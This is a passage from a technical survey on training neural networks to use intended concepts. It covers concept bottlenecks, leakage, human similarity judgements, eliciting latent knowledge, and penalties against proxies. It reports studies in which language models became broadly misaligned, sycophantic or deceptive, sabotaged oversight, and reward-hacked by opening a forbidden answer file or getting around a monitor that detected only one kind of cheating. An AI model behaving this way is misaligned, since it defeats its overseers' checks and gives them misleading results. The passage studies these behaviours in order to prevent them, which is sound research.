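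In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature for harmful "jailbreak" characters produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, more than any of the fine-tuning had. Vetter and colleagues also included a control that many such studies lack. In three of the models, they strengthened randomly chosen features whose activity had also changed after fine-tuning, and these produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 percent of the time on average. The features selected for their meaning averaged 2.2 to 4.6 percent, even though most of them had little effect.

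No single feature explains all of the misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found that weakening the features that most effectively caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it in the tuned models. Different features also produced different kinds of misalignment, from declarations of world domination to rigid views about gender.

The type of training text matters too. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. Wang and colleagues likewise found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly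 misaligned. A harmful theme is evidently not enough, and the format of an assistant's answer may matter because it links the harmful character to the model's own role, though the phrasing of machine-written text could also explain the difference in Vetter and colleagues' experiment.

*Reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in how its work is checked, is a more realistic worry for developers than deliberately bad advice. Vetter and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that reinforcement learning with badly specified rewards can lead to emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment spread less widely after reward hacking on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious, so testing only for openly malicious answers would have missed the change.

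Persona features may help developers catch such changes early. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and its activity sometimes rose before the models' sampled answers revealed a problem. A developer could track it at each checkpoint alongside tests of deception and sabotage. But a large rise isn't enough to identify the cause, because Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activity changed and how strongly it affected misalignment. Developers would still need to intervene on each suspicious feature to test its effect.

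## Add concept labels and human judgements to the objective

Most of the objectives so far score a network's outputs and leave the network to form whatever concepts help. A designer can also put the intended concepts into the loss, either as labels for each concept or as people's judgements about which inputs are alike. Both take human effort, so much of the research is about how few labels are enough. A harder problem is that the people who supply the labels can be wrong.

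### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea with a simple recipe: resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron per concept, and train those neurons to match concept labels. If $g(x)$ is the list of predicted concepts and $f$ turns the list into an answer, the joint loss is

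$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j \mathcal L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big),$$

where $c_j$ is the label for concept $j$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. One can also train the two parts separately, so that $f$ learns from the true concepts instead of the predicted ones.

Koh and colleagues tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 labelled attributes such as wing colour. The joint model misclassified 19.9 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. It got 3.1 percent of the attributes wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9.3 percent wrong. On knee X-rays with ten labelled clinical findings, the joint model graded arthritis slightly better than the ordinary one. A person can also correct a predicted concept and see how the answer changes. Correcting two of the ten X-ray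 findings lowered the typical grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

These corrections work because the answer depends only on the named neurons. Koh and colleagues also trained a network without a bottleneck to predict the same attributes as an extra task. It had the lowest error on bird species, 16.2 percent, but correcting one of its predicted attributes would not change the predicted species. An extra concept loss makes a network encode a concept, while a bottleneck also makes its answer depend on the neuron labelled with that concept.

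Concept labels can also weaken a network's reliance on a proxy such as the background. In another experiment, each species appeared against one kind of background during training, such as a forest path, and a different kind at test time. The ordinary network's error was 62.7 percent and the joint model's was 48.2 percent. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appeared against several backgrounds and no single background could predict it. This advantage depends on the choice of concepts. If every bird with webbed feet stands in front of water, a label for webbed feet is as confounded with the background as the label "waterbird".

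### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when a neuron named for one concept carries other information that helps predict the answer. Suppose the neuron for "webbed feet" outputs 0.91 for ducks and 0.99 for gulls. Both values count as yes, so its accuracy on the concept is perfect, but the next layer can use the difference to separate ducks from gulls. If the two birds are equally common, this encoding raises the neuron's average loss from nearly zero to about 0.05. It can lower the loss on species by up to $\log 2\approx0.69$, so it can lower the total loss unless $\lambda$ is above about 13. Values closer to 1 would raise the neuron's loss even less. Koh and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.01 for the birds.

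*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation *sufficient* if it retains everything about a variable and *minimal* if it contains nothing else. The concept loss rewards sufficiency but does not require minimality.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the listed concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

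They measure leakage by how much more a predicted concept $\hat c_i$ reveals about the answer than the true concept $c_i$ does:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. If the data contain only ducks and gulls, "webbed feet" is always true and gives no information about the species, but the neuron identifies the species completely, so the score is 1. A second score compares how much information the predicted concepts give about one another with how much the true concepts give.

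Leakage may not affect accuracy at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on the same artificial data, and both got about 99 percent of concepts and answers right. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a final layer trained on the true concepts, and the other was 30 percentage points less accurate. The second model had passed on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, and these could carry more extra information. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

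Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage, but not to zero, and above roughly 10 the models often learned the task badly. Adding missing concepts to the list also makes leakage less useful for the task. The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts separately and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that this lowers accuracy. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept by a vector, which improves accuracy but allows far more leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score of 0.098 for such a model and 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, based on only one training run of each.

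In the same comparison, the model with the lowest leakage score, 0.002, predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore meaningful only if changing the concepts changes the answer. For this reason, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats any path around the bottleneck as a form of leakage.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage without estimating mutual information. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so if the retrained model still predicts answers better than chance, the information must have leaked through.

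None of these tests would catch a neuron that is meant to detect webbed feet but gives an unambiguous yes in response to water. To catch it, a designer needs pictures that show webbed feet without water or water without webbed feet.

Readable neurons don't always require concept labels. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) expanded CLIP's output to 55,296 features and allowed no negative values. Only about 0.7 percent of the features were active at a time, and average classification accuracy was 75.6 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for a conventional version. But training determined which concepts these features represented, so a designer who needs a particular concept would still have to look for it and might not find it.

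### One labelled example per concept

Labelling 112 attributes is expensive, and far fewer labels may be enough where a known rule connects the concepts to the answer. In the digit-sum example, labelling two digits ruled out all 62 unintended readings. This assumes the network reads every picture of a given digit the same way. An ordinary network could memorise the two labelled pictures and misread all the others.

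Andolfi and Giunchiglia make this harder by classifying each picture according to its distance from labelled examples. The network turns a picture into a representation $z$, and the average representation of the labelled pictures of concept $c$ is that concept's *prototype*, $\mu_c$. The probability of each concept is

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-\lVert z-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}}.$$

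Suppose a picture of a 2 and a picture of an 8 each lie at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for their own digit and 4 from the prototype for 5. The network then assigns the reading 2 + 8 a probability $e^{6}\approx403$ times that of 5 + 5. Both readings give the right sum, so the label doesn't distinguish between them. But the gradient strengthens each valid reading in proportion to its current probability, so training reinforces 2 + 8 far more than 5 + 5.

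With one labelled example per concept, this raised a standard neurosymbolic system's F1 score for recognising digits from 4 to 96 percent. On a task with patterns of coloured shapes, the score rose from 25 to 94 percent. F1 penalises both missed and false detections. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts if the pictures of each concept form a separate cluster. If pictures of a 2 start out closer to the prototype for 5 than to the one for 2, training could reinforce the mistake.

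*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to design a new loss for each set of rules. Its method stores combinations of concepts that satisfy the rules, weights those that fit an example's label by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. With one labelled picture per digit, it identified 96 percent of digits correctly on the addition task and 99 percent on small Sudoku boards. An earlier method that searched the valid combinations without prototypes identified 27 and 32 percent. The new method was about as accurate as Andolfi and Giunchiglia's and took up to 50 percent less time per pass through the data.

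Handwritten digits and simple shapes form clusters easily, so these numbers probably overstate what one example can do for a concept such as "dangerous driving". Andolfi and Giunchiglia do report better concepts on real driving scenes, but Marconato and colleagues describe preventing shortcuts without substantial annotation as an open problem.

### Matching human similarity judgements

Some concepts are hard to list, but people can still say which things belong together. In the *odd-one-out* task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to texture and background colour.

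Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used such judgements to retrain vision models. If $S_{ij}$ is the dot product between a model's representations of pictures $i$ and $j$, the probability that the model pairs them and rejects picture $k$ is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

If the similarity is 3 between fox and starfish, 2 between fox and cat, and 1 between cat and starfish, the model picks the cat as the odd one out with probability 0.67 and the starfish with probability 0.24. Training on people's choices moves the fox's representation towards the cat's and away from the starfish's.

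The human data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. It covers only 1,854 pictures, and Lampinen and Greff explain that large models trained directly on so few pictures immediately overfit and forget many of their skills. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

1. They froze SigLIP, a model trained on captions, and fitted a linear transformation (plus a constant) to its representations so that they matched people's judgements. The target included how uncertain people were, not just which picture they chose. The result served as a teacher.
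2. They sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations. They then drew 10 million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities.
3. They fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities.

In the preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) write the students' loss as

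$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p^{\text{student}})\big]+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the student's original weights. The second term discourages the student from forgetting finer distinctions.

To test the students, the researchers collected new judgements at three levels from 473 people. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the majority's. Guessing would score 33 percent.

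| Pictures to compare | Before | After | One person with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The gain was largest for broad categories. For example, an untuned classifier placed lizards near plants with similar colours and textures, but after tuning it placed them near other animals. For these categories, the students agreed with the majority more often than individual people did, which is possible because a majority vote averages out individual differences. Two large multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better untuned vision models or slightly better, so adding language had not closed the gap.

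Performance on other tasks also improved. With a single labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On photographs chosen because models misclassify them, it rose by up to 9.5 points. In a further study, every participant agreed with a tuned student more often than with a control model when the two disagreed. The control relied more on superficial features of style.

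Similarity judgements don't record the reasons behind them. Someone who picks the starfish as the odd one out may be thinking of legs, fur or habitat. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that their models don't account for context, that similarity may differ between people and cultures, and that people make mistakes a technical system should not copy. The student models learned from the teacher model's approximation of human judgements, so they can inherit its errors too. These experiments support using similarity judgements to improve the general organisation of a representation, but a designer who wants to exclude a known proxy needs more specific data.

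### Examples that separate the proxy from the intended concept

The same task can test a particular proxy if the designer chooses the pictures for it. For example, the pictures could show a duck on a lake, a duck in a meadow and a sparrow by a lake. Someone who compares the birds will pick the sparrow as the odd one out, while someone who compares the backgrounds will pick the duck in the meadow. Pictures of three randomly chosen animals would rarely distinguish these two ways of judging.

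Ordinary labels can do the same job, but a few separating examples may have little effect for a long time. In the earlier linear example, colour had three times the scale of shape. Suppose the label follows shape, and colour disagrees with it on 1 percent of examples. The lowest loss now requires the network to ignore colour entirely. With squared error, the speeds at which gradient descent removes the two parts of the error are the eigenvalues of

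$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2.94\\2.94&9\end{pmatrix},$$

which are about 9.96 and 0.036. The network quickly learns a mixture that is mostly colour, then shifts the weight from colour to shape about 280 times more slowly. If the designer gives the disagreeing examples half of the total weight, the slower speed rises to 1, which is 28 times as fast. A network with only two weights can't memorise exceptions, but a large one can, so collecting new separating examples is safer than repeating a few old ones.

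### Validation on proxies that training did not use

A designer can write separating examples only for proxies that someone has thought of. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose treating the remaining risk as a sampling problem. They would express an intention as many separate requirements, which they call "proxies" because each captures only part of what the designer wants. They would then train on some of these requirements and test on others. Each requirement has its own loss, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable performance.

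A self-driving car might be required to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads and to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Setting a separate threshold for each requirement prevents slightly better imitation on thousands of ordinary roads from outweighing a dangerous mistake in an emergency, as it could in a single average loss.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work out how much testing is enough. Suppose a developer draws $n$ new requirements at random and tests a finished model on $k$ examples of each, with losses between 0 and 1. If the model passes every test, the developer can rule out, at confidence level $1-\delta$, that it misses more than a share $\epsilon$ of all requirements by more than $\gamma$, provided that

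$$k\ge\frac{\log 2}{2\gamma^2},\qquad n\ge\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

For $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, that means 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples. Measuring how much worse the model does on new requirements than on the training ones takes more. The simplest method they analyse needs 3,506 new requirements to estimate that gap to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. (It measures the gap in squared violations of the thresholds.)

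The guarantee covers only the collection from which the developer draws. If nobody includes a requirement about watermarks, passing 120 others is no evidence that a classifier ignores watermarks, and a thousand near-copies of one requirement add little. The developer must also fix the model before testing, because a test used to choose between models no longer gives an unbiased check of the one chosen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a collection that faithfully represents an intention, and how many training requirements a model needs before it does well on new ones. Their proposal is still useful to a designer with a list of proxies, who can set some aside for testing before training begins.

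### Eliciting latent knowledge

All of these methods assume that people know the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described what can go wrong when people don't know it. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a convincing fake. To forecast the video well, the predictor may have to represent the theft, even though a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

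The developers therefore train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?". Its labels come from people who judged earlier cases. Two reporters fit those labels equally well:

- The *direct translator* answers according to what the predictor represents about the diamond.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and answers that.

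If people judged every training case correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on all of those cases, so the proxy "a person would believe it" is perfectly confounded with "it is true". For ducks and lakes, the remedy was a labelled picture in which the two disagree. Here, the reporters disagree only on cases that people label wrongly. The human simulator fits those labels and the direct translator does not, so adding such cases to the training set favours the wrong reporter.

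Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider changing the objective instead. One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters:

$$\mathcal L(R)=\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}(R)+\lambda\,K(R),$$

where $K(R)$ is the length of the shortest description of reporter $R$. A human simulator needs a model of how people interpret videos, which seems complicated. A direct translator may only need to find where the predictor represents the diamond.

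Their counterexample is a predictor that represents the world very differently from people, perhaps as interacting particles with nothing that corresponds neatly to a diamond. The translator has to define "diamond" in those terms, and its description may get longer as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. The human simulator's description doesn't have to get longer, because people stay the same. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits, and the translator takes 1 million for a small predictor and 100 million for a large one. The penalty then selects the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the large one. The simulator could be even shorter if the predictor already contains a model of human beliefs, as a language model trained on human writing plausibly does.

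The three researchers wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found one coherent counterexample. Such a counterexample doesn't show that a complexity penalty would fail on a typical network. A developer can test a reporter by withholding information from the labellers. If the labellers see footage from one camera and the experimenters see footage from five, the experimenters can check whether the reporter repeats the labellers' mistakes. The test can't cover questions nobody can check, but a reporter that fails it is unsafe to trust on those questions.

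### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The counterexample depends on a predictor whose concepts are unlike ours. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which John Wentworth set out in 2021, holds that such predictors should be unusual. It says that only a small summary of any part of the world matters to things far away from it, and that many different learners, including people, will form concepts that match those summaries. For example, the temperature of a gas is useful for many predictions, while the positions of individual molecules are useful for almost none.

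A short argument shows when two learners must have the same concept. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as the first and second halves of a very long series of tosses of a biased coin. One learner has a summary $A$ that explains everything the parts have in common, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $A$. Another learner has a summary $B$ that can be worked out from either part alone. Given $A$, the value of $B$ from $X_1$ is independent of its value from $X_2$, yet the two always match. Independent quantities can always match only if they are constant, so $A$ determines $B$. If both summaries have both properties, each determines the other, and the learners have the same concept up to relabelling. For the coin, that concept is its bias. Wentworth and David Lorell have proved versions that allow for small errors.

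The argument does not establish that trained networks form such summaries, or that most human concepts are summaries of this kind. "Diamond" is a good candidate, but "fair" or "helpful" may depend more on human preferences than on the structure of the world. The hypothesis also would not settle which concept a network relies on. Water is as natural a concept as waterbird, and in a world full of people, what people believe is a natural concept too. The hypothesis, if true, makes the direct translator simpler, but it may also simplify the human simulator.

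Huh and colleagues reported that capable models converge, which is indirect support, though the convergence weakens for fine distinctions. Direct comparisons between networks and people have given mixed results. *MAME* found that people and a standard image network agree closely on high-level features of images but differ in low-level processing. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks with various architectures and kinds of training can match human judgements of shapes well, but that the best-matching layer varies greatly between networks.

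Muttenthaler and colleagues' results are mixed evidence on whether capable learners organise the world as people do. Before tuning, one classifier matched people's broad categories only 36.1 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. But DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions, reached 57.4 percent, not far below the 61.9 percent for individual people. The teacher, which only applied a linear transformation to a frozen SigLIP model's representations, matched 61.7 percent of human choices on the THINGS test, where the estimated ceiling was 66.7 percent. SigLIP had therefore already encoded most of the information needed to predict those choices, even where the distances between its representations did not reflect it.

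This favours a modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks often encode everyday human concepts but don't necessarily give them much weight. But all these models learned from pictures that people took and selected, and SigLIP also learned from captions that people wrote. The models may have learned human concepts from those choices rather than from the structure of the world. Training on data that no person selected, such as recordings from cameras at random locations, would be a better test. Researchers could then check whether a few labelled examples are enough to locate a human concept in the network, and whether changing the network's representation of that concept alters its predictions as people would expect.

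## Penalise reliance on an unwanted concept during training

Concept labels and similarity judgements put the intended concept into the loss. A designer who already suspects a particular proxy can also penalise the network for using it. Fel and colleagues write the objective as

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\omega(\theta),$$

where $\omega$ measures how far the network breaks a rule about one of its internal concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. If many networks have the same task loss, the penalty favours those that follow the rule.

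### Rules about expression and rules about reliance

A rule against *expression* limits how much of a concept appears in a model's outputs or activations, while a rule against *reliance* limits how much the output depends on the concept. "Don't open the file with the answers" is a rule about expression. Under a rule about reliance, a reward model may detect that a response agrees with the user, but it should not score the response higher for that reason.

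To penalise expression, the designer runs a probe $g$ on the activation $z_t$ at each token of a generated response, and a function $\rho$ turns each score into a cost that is never negative:

$$\omega=\mathbb E\sum_t \rho\big(g(z_t)\big)$$

In reinforcement learning, this means subtracting the penalty from the reward. The activations can come from the model being trained, from a frozen copy of it, or from a different model run on the same text.

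Reliance depends on the model's own computation, so a second model that reads the text can't measure it. Let $s(z)$ be the score that the rest of the network computes from an activation $z$, and let $v$ be the concept's direction. The simplest reliance penalty is the squared slope of the score along that direction:

$$\omega=\mathbb E\big[(\nabla_z s(z)\cdot v)^2\big]$$

It is zero when a small shift of $z$ along $v$ leaves the score unchanged, even if a probe can still read the concept from $z$.

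### The gradient penalty in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $z=(b,\,3g)$, where $b$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $g$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The background has three times the scale of the bird, as colour had three times the scale of shape in the kernel example. The score is $s=w_b\,b+3w_g\,g$. Its gradient with respect to $z$ is $(w_b,w_g)$, and the background direction is $v=(0,1)$, so the penalty is $w_g^2$. On perfectly confounded photographs, with labels of $\pm1$ and squared error, the objective is

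$$\tfrac12\,(1-w_b-3w_g)^2+\lambda\,w_g^2 .$$

Without the penalty, gradient descent from zero stops at $w_b=0.1$ and $w_g=0.3$. A waterbird on land then scores $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, so the network classifies it as a landbird. With any positive $\lambda$, the objective reaches zero only at $w_b=1$ and $w_g=0$, and the same bird scores 1.

The size of $\lambda$ doesn't change this solution, but it affects how quickly training reaches it. The slowest part of the error shrinks at a rate of about 0.02 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.68 with $\lambda=10$. If a designer uses a weak penalty and stops training early, the network may still rely mostly on the background.

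The choice of the direction $v$ matters more than the strength of the penalty. If the designer computes the difference of means from the confounded photographs, $v$ is proportional to $(1,3)$ and the penalty is proportional to $(w_b+3w_g)^2$. The task loss contains the same sum, so the penalty makes all the scores smaller without changing the balance between bird and background.

Fel and colleagues tried seven ways to measure reliance. *Shuffle*, for example, replaces an activation's background coordinate with the coordinate from another picture and measures how much the score changes. They prove that for a linear score on fixed activations, all seven penalties equal a constant times $(w\cdot v)^2$, so they favour the same solution. The choice of penalty matters when training can also change the activations. *Gradient × Input* squares the product of the score's slope and the activation's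 background coordinate, $(\nabla_z s\cdot v)(z\cdot v)$. Training can lower this penalty by making the score ignore the background or by removing the background from the activation.

### The confounded birds

The experiment used the stricter version of Waterbirds, in which the background matches the type of bird in all 2,066 training photographs. Fel and colleagues started from DINOv2 and computed the background direction from the 128 pictures that show each of 64 other birds on both backgrounds. They did not need bird-type labels for these pictures. When they trained the whole network, they recomputed the direction from the same pictures every 100 steps. The test set contained 256 new birds, half waterbirds and half landbirds.

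The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, averaged over three runs. The ranges show how the results vary across the different penalties.

| Training | Where the penalty applied | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, no penalty | – | 51.6% |
| Whole network | Last layer | 93–97.7% |
| Whole network | Ninth block | 85.9–93.8% |
| Linear output on a frozen encoder | Last layer | Above 95% |
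| Nonlinear output on a frozen encoder | Last layer | Above 94% |

The improvement comes from the penalty together with the 128 extra pictures, in which the two concepts are not confounded. Ordinary training could also use those pictures if someone labelled the birds in them. The method therefore needs fewer labels, but it still needs examples that separate the two concepts. A designer who can label those examples should compare the penalty with ordinary training on them.

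With frozen encoders, penalising the difference of means gave about 90 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with about 80 percent for penalising a logistic probe's direction.

When the encoder could change but the penalised direction was held fixed, the network began to encode the background along a new direction. Recomputing the direction helped if it was done often enough. With an update every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85 to 95 percent after the first update and stayed there. When updates came only every 5,000 steps, the network's use of the background increased again between updates.

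Fel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the proxies. They trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using 1,152 training images in which every patient with the condition also had a chest drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3 percent worst-group accuracy, and training on balanced data reached 56.0 percent. A language model looked at the images that most activated each of 120 sparse autoencoder features and rated how likely each feature was to be a spurious cue. Its instructions did not mention drains, but it selected features for drains, electrode leads and text on the image. Penalising reliance on these features matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases. The advantage over balanced training is uncertain because the test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

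### Sycophancy in preference training

A penalty is most useful when the unwanted signal is hard to find in the data. Blank and colleagues reported in 2026 that the language model OLMo 3 became much more sycophantic during DPO, measured by how often it changed its answer to a factual question after a user objected. But Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the training responses, and it classed fewer than 1 percent as sycophantic. More of those were rejected responses than chosen ones.

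A likely explanation is that most of the chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, which is far less sycophantic. The contrast between the two models may teach sycophancy even if no single response displays it. Removing 30,000 pairs selected with a sycophancy probe, out of roughly 125,000, had only a small effect.

Fel and colleagues instead penalised how much DPO's preference margin (the quantity inside its sigmoid) depended on a sycophancy direction. They estimated the direction from conversations in which the model either gave in or kept its answer. With Gradient × Input, the 7-billion-weight model stayed about as sycophantic as it had been before DPO and kept DPO's benchmark gains. The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, after a small search for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because ordinary DPO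 had raised its sycophancy less.

Data filtering, inoculation prompting and subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate. With all three, sycophancy fell only when the model also lost some of what it learned from DPO. The Shuffle and noise penalties also performed poorly, although they have the same optimum as Gradient × Input in the linear case. Designers should therefore test several penalties on their own task.

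### Reward hacking on number puzzles

For reward hacking, Fel and colleagues penalised expression. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target number by arithmetic. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the exact target was in a separate file that the model was told not to open. A solution earned a reward between 0.8 and 1, with the highest reward for solving the puzzle on the first attempt. The model could earn full reward by opening the file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

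A probe scored every token for signs of the forbidden action. If $M_i$ is the highest score in response $i$, the new reward was

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda\,\frac{M_i-\bar M}{\sigma_M},$$

where $\bar M$ and $\sigma_M$ are the mean and standard deviation over 32 responses to the same prompt. With $\lambda$ at its maximum of 0.4, a response one standard deviation above the mean lost 0.4. That is more than the bonus of at most 0.2 for solving the puzzle at the first attempt.

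With ordinary training, the share of responses that opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 percent within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. Adding a penalty along a random direction made no difference. With a penalty along the real direction, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end it solved 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles honestly. Discarding the responses that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

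The effect carried over to chess puzzles, on which the model had not trained and which also came with a forbidden solution file:

| Training on number puzzles | Opened the chess file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 99% | 1% |
| GRPO with a penalty | 0.4% or less | 48–71% |

These effects are large, but in this task the model could easily learn to earn full reward without cheating. A penalty may do less where cheating is the only practical way to score well.

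The probe also has to detect every important way of cheating. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a similar puzzle that allowed three kinds of cheating. Their monitor read the responses and could detect only one kind, replacing the test with a trivial one. Penalising what the monitor detected eliminated that method, but the model learned to remove a constraint from the test instead, in about 26 percent of responses.

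### Four alternatives to a penalty

Four other methods change what the network learns from its training examples without adding a penalty on the concept. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced *gradient routing* in a 2024 paper of the same name. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *preventative steering* in *Persona Vectors*, and two groups described *inoculation prompting*.

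| Method | What happens during training | What the designer must know beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | Remove the concept's directions from the activations | Directions that contain the concept | Useful information in those directions is unavailable |
| Gradient routing | Confine updates from flagged examples to separate weights, then delete those weights | How to recognise at least some bad examples | Deletion can remove useful skills; results are sensitive to settings |
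| Preventative steering | Add the unwanted direction to the activations, then stop adding it after training | A direction that produces the trait | The trait often remains in part; refusals can change |
| Inoculation prompting | Ask for the unwanted trait in the prompt, then drop the request after training | A prompt that reliably produces the trait | Related prompts can bring the trait back |

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting work by making the unwanted trait likely before the update. If a prompt that asks for insecure code raises the probability $p$ of an insecure token from 0.1 to 0.9, the push from supervised fine-tuning, which is proportional to $1-p$, falls from 0.9 to 0.1. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "explaining away" the concept, and shows that data filtering and subtracting a concept score from the reward follow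 the same principle. Concept ablation instead removes the concept from the computation.

In the two-dimensional bird example, steering adds the same amount to every picture's background coordinate. This changes every score equally, and a constant in the score can cancel the change. As Fel and colleagues point out, the best weights then stay the same. This suggests that steering works better on traits that most training examples share, such as a malicious tone, than on proxies that vary from one example to the next.

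Ablating the background coordinate during training prevents new reliance on it but doesn't remove existing reliance, because setting the coordinate to zero gives its weight no gradient. Suppose a pretrained network starts with a background weight of $w_g=0.3$. Training raises the bird weight $w_b$ to 1 and leaves $w_g$ at 0.3. If the designer then stops ablating, the land background subtracts 0.9 from a waterbird's score, leaving only $1-0.9=0.1$.

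### Evidence on steering and inoculation

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using nine training sets that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave a better trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one than concept ablation did. But results varied greatly between training sets, and the confidence intervals were wide.

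Inoculation prompting worked poorly when the prompt could not make the original model show the trait. In one case, the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. No prompt could make the original model use the cipher, and inoculation failed to stop the model from learning it.

Riché and colleagues therefore trained a small set of extra weights, an *inoculation adapter*, on the unwanted trait alone. They froze this adapter, attached it while training a second one on the mixed data, and then discarded the first. This worked for the cipher and strongly suppressed unwanted traits overall, although the simplest version kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

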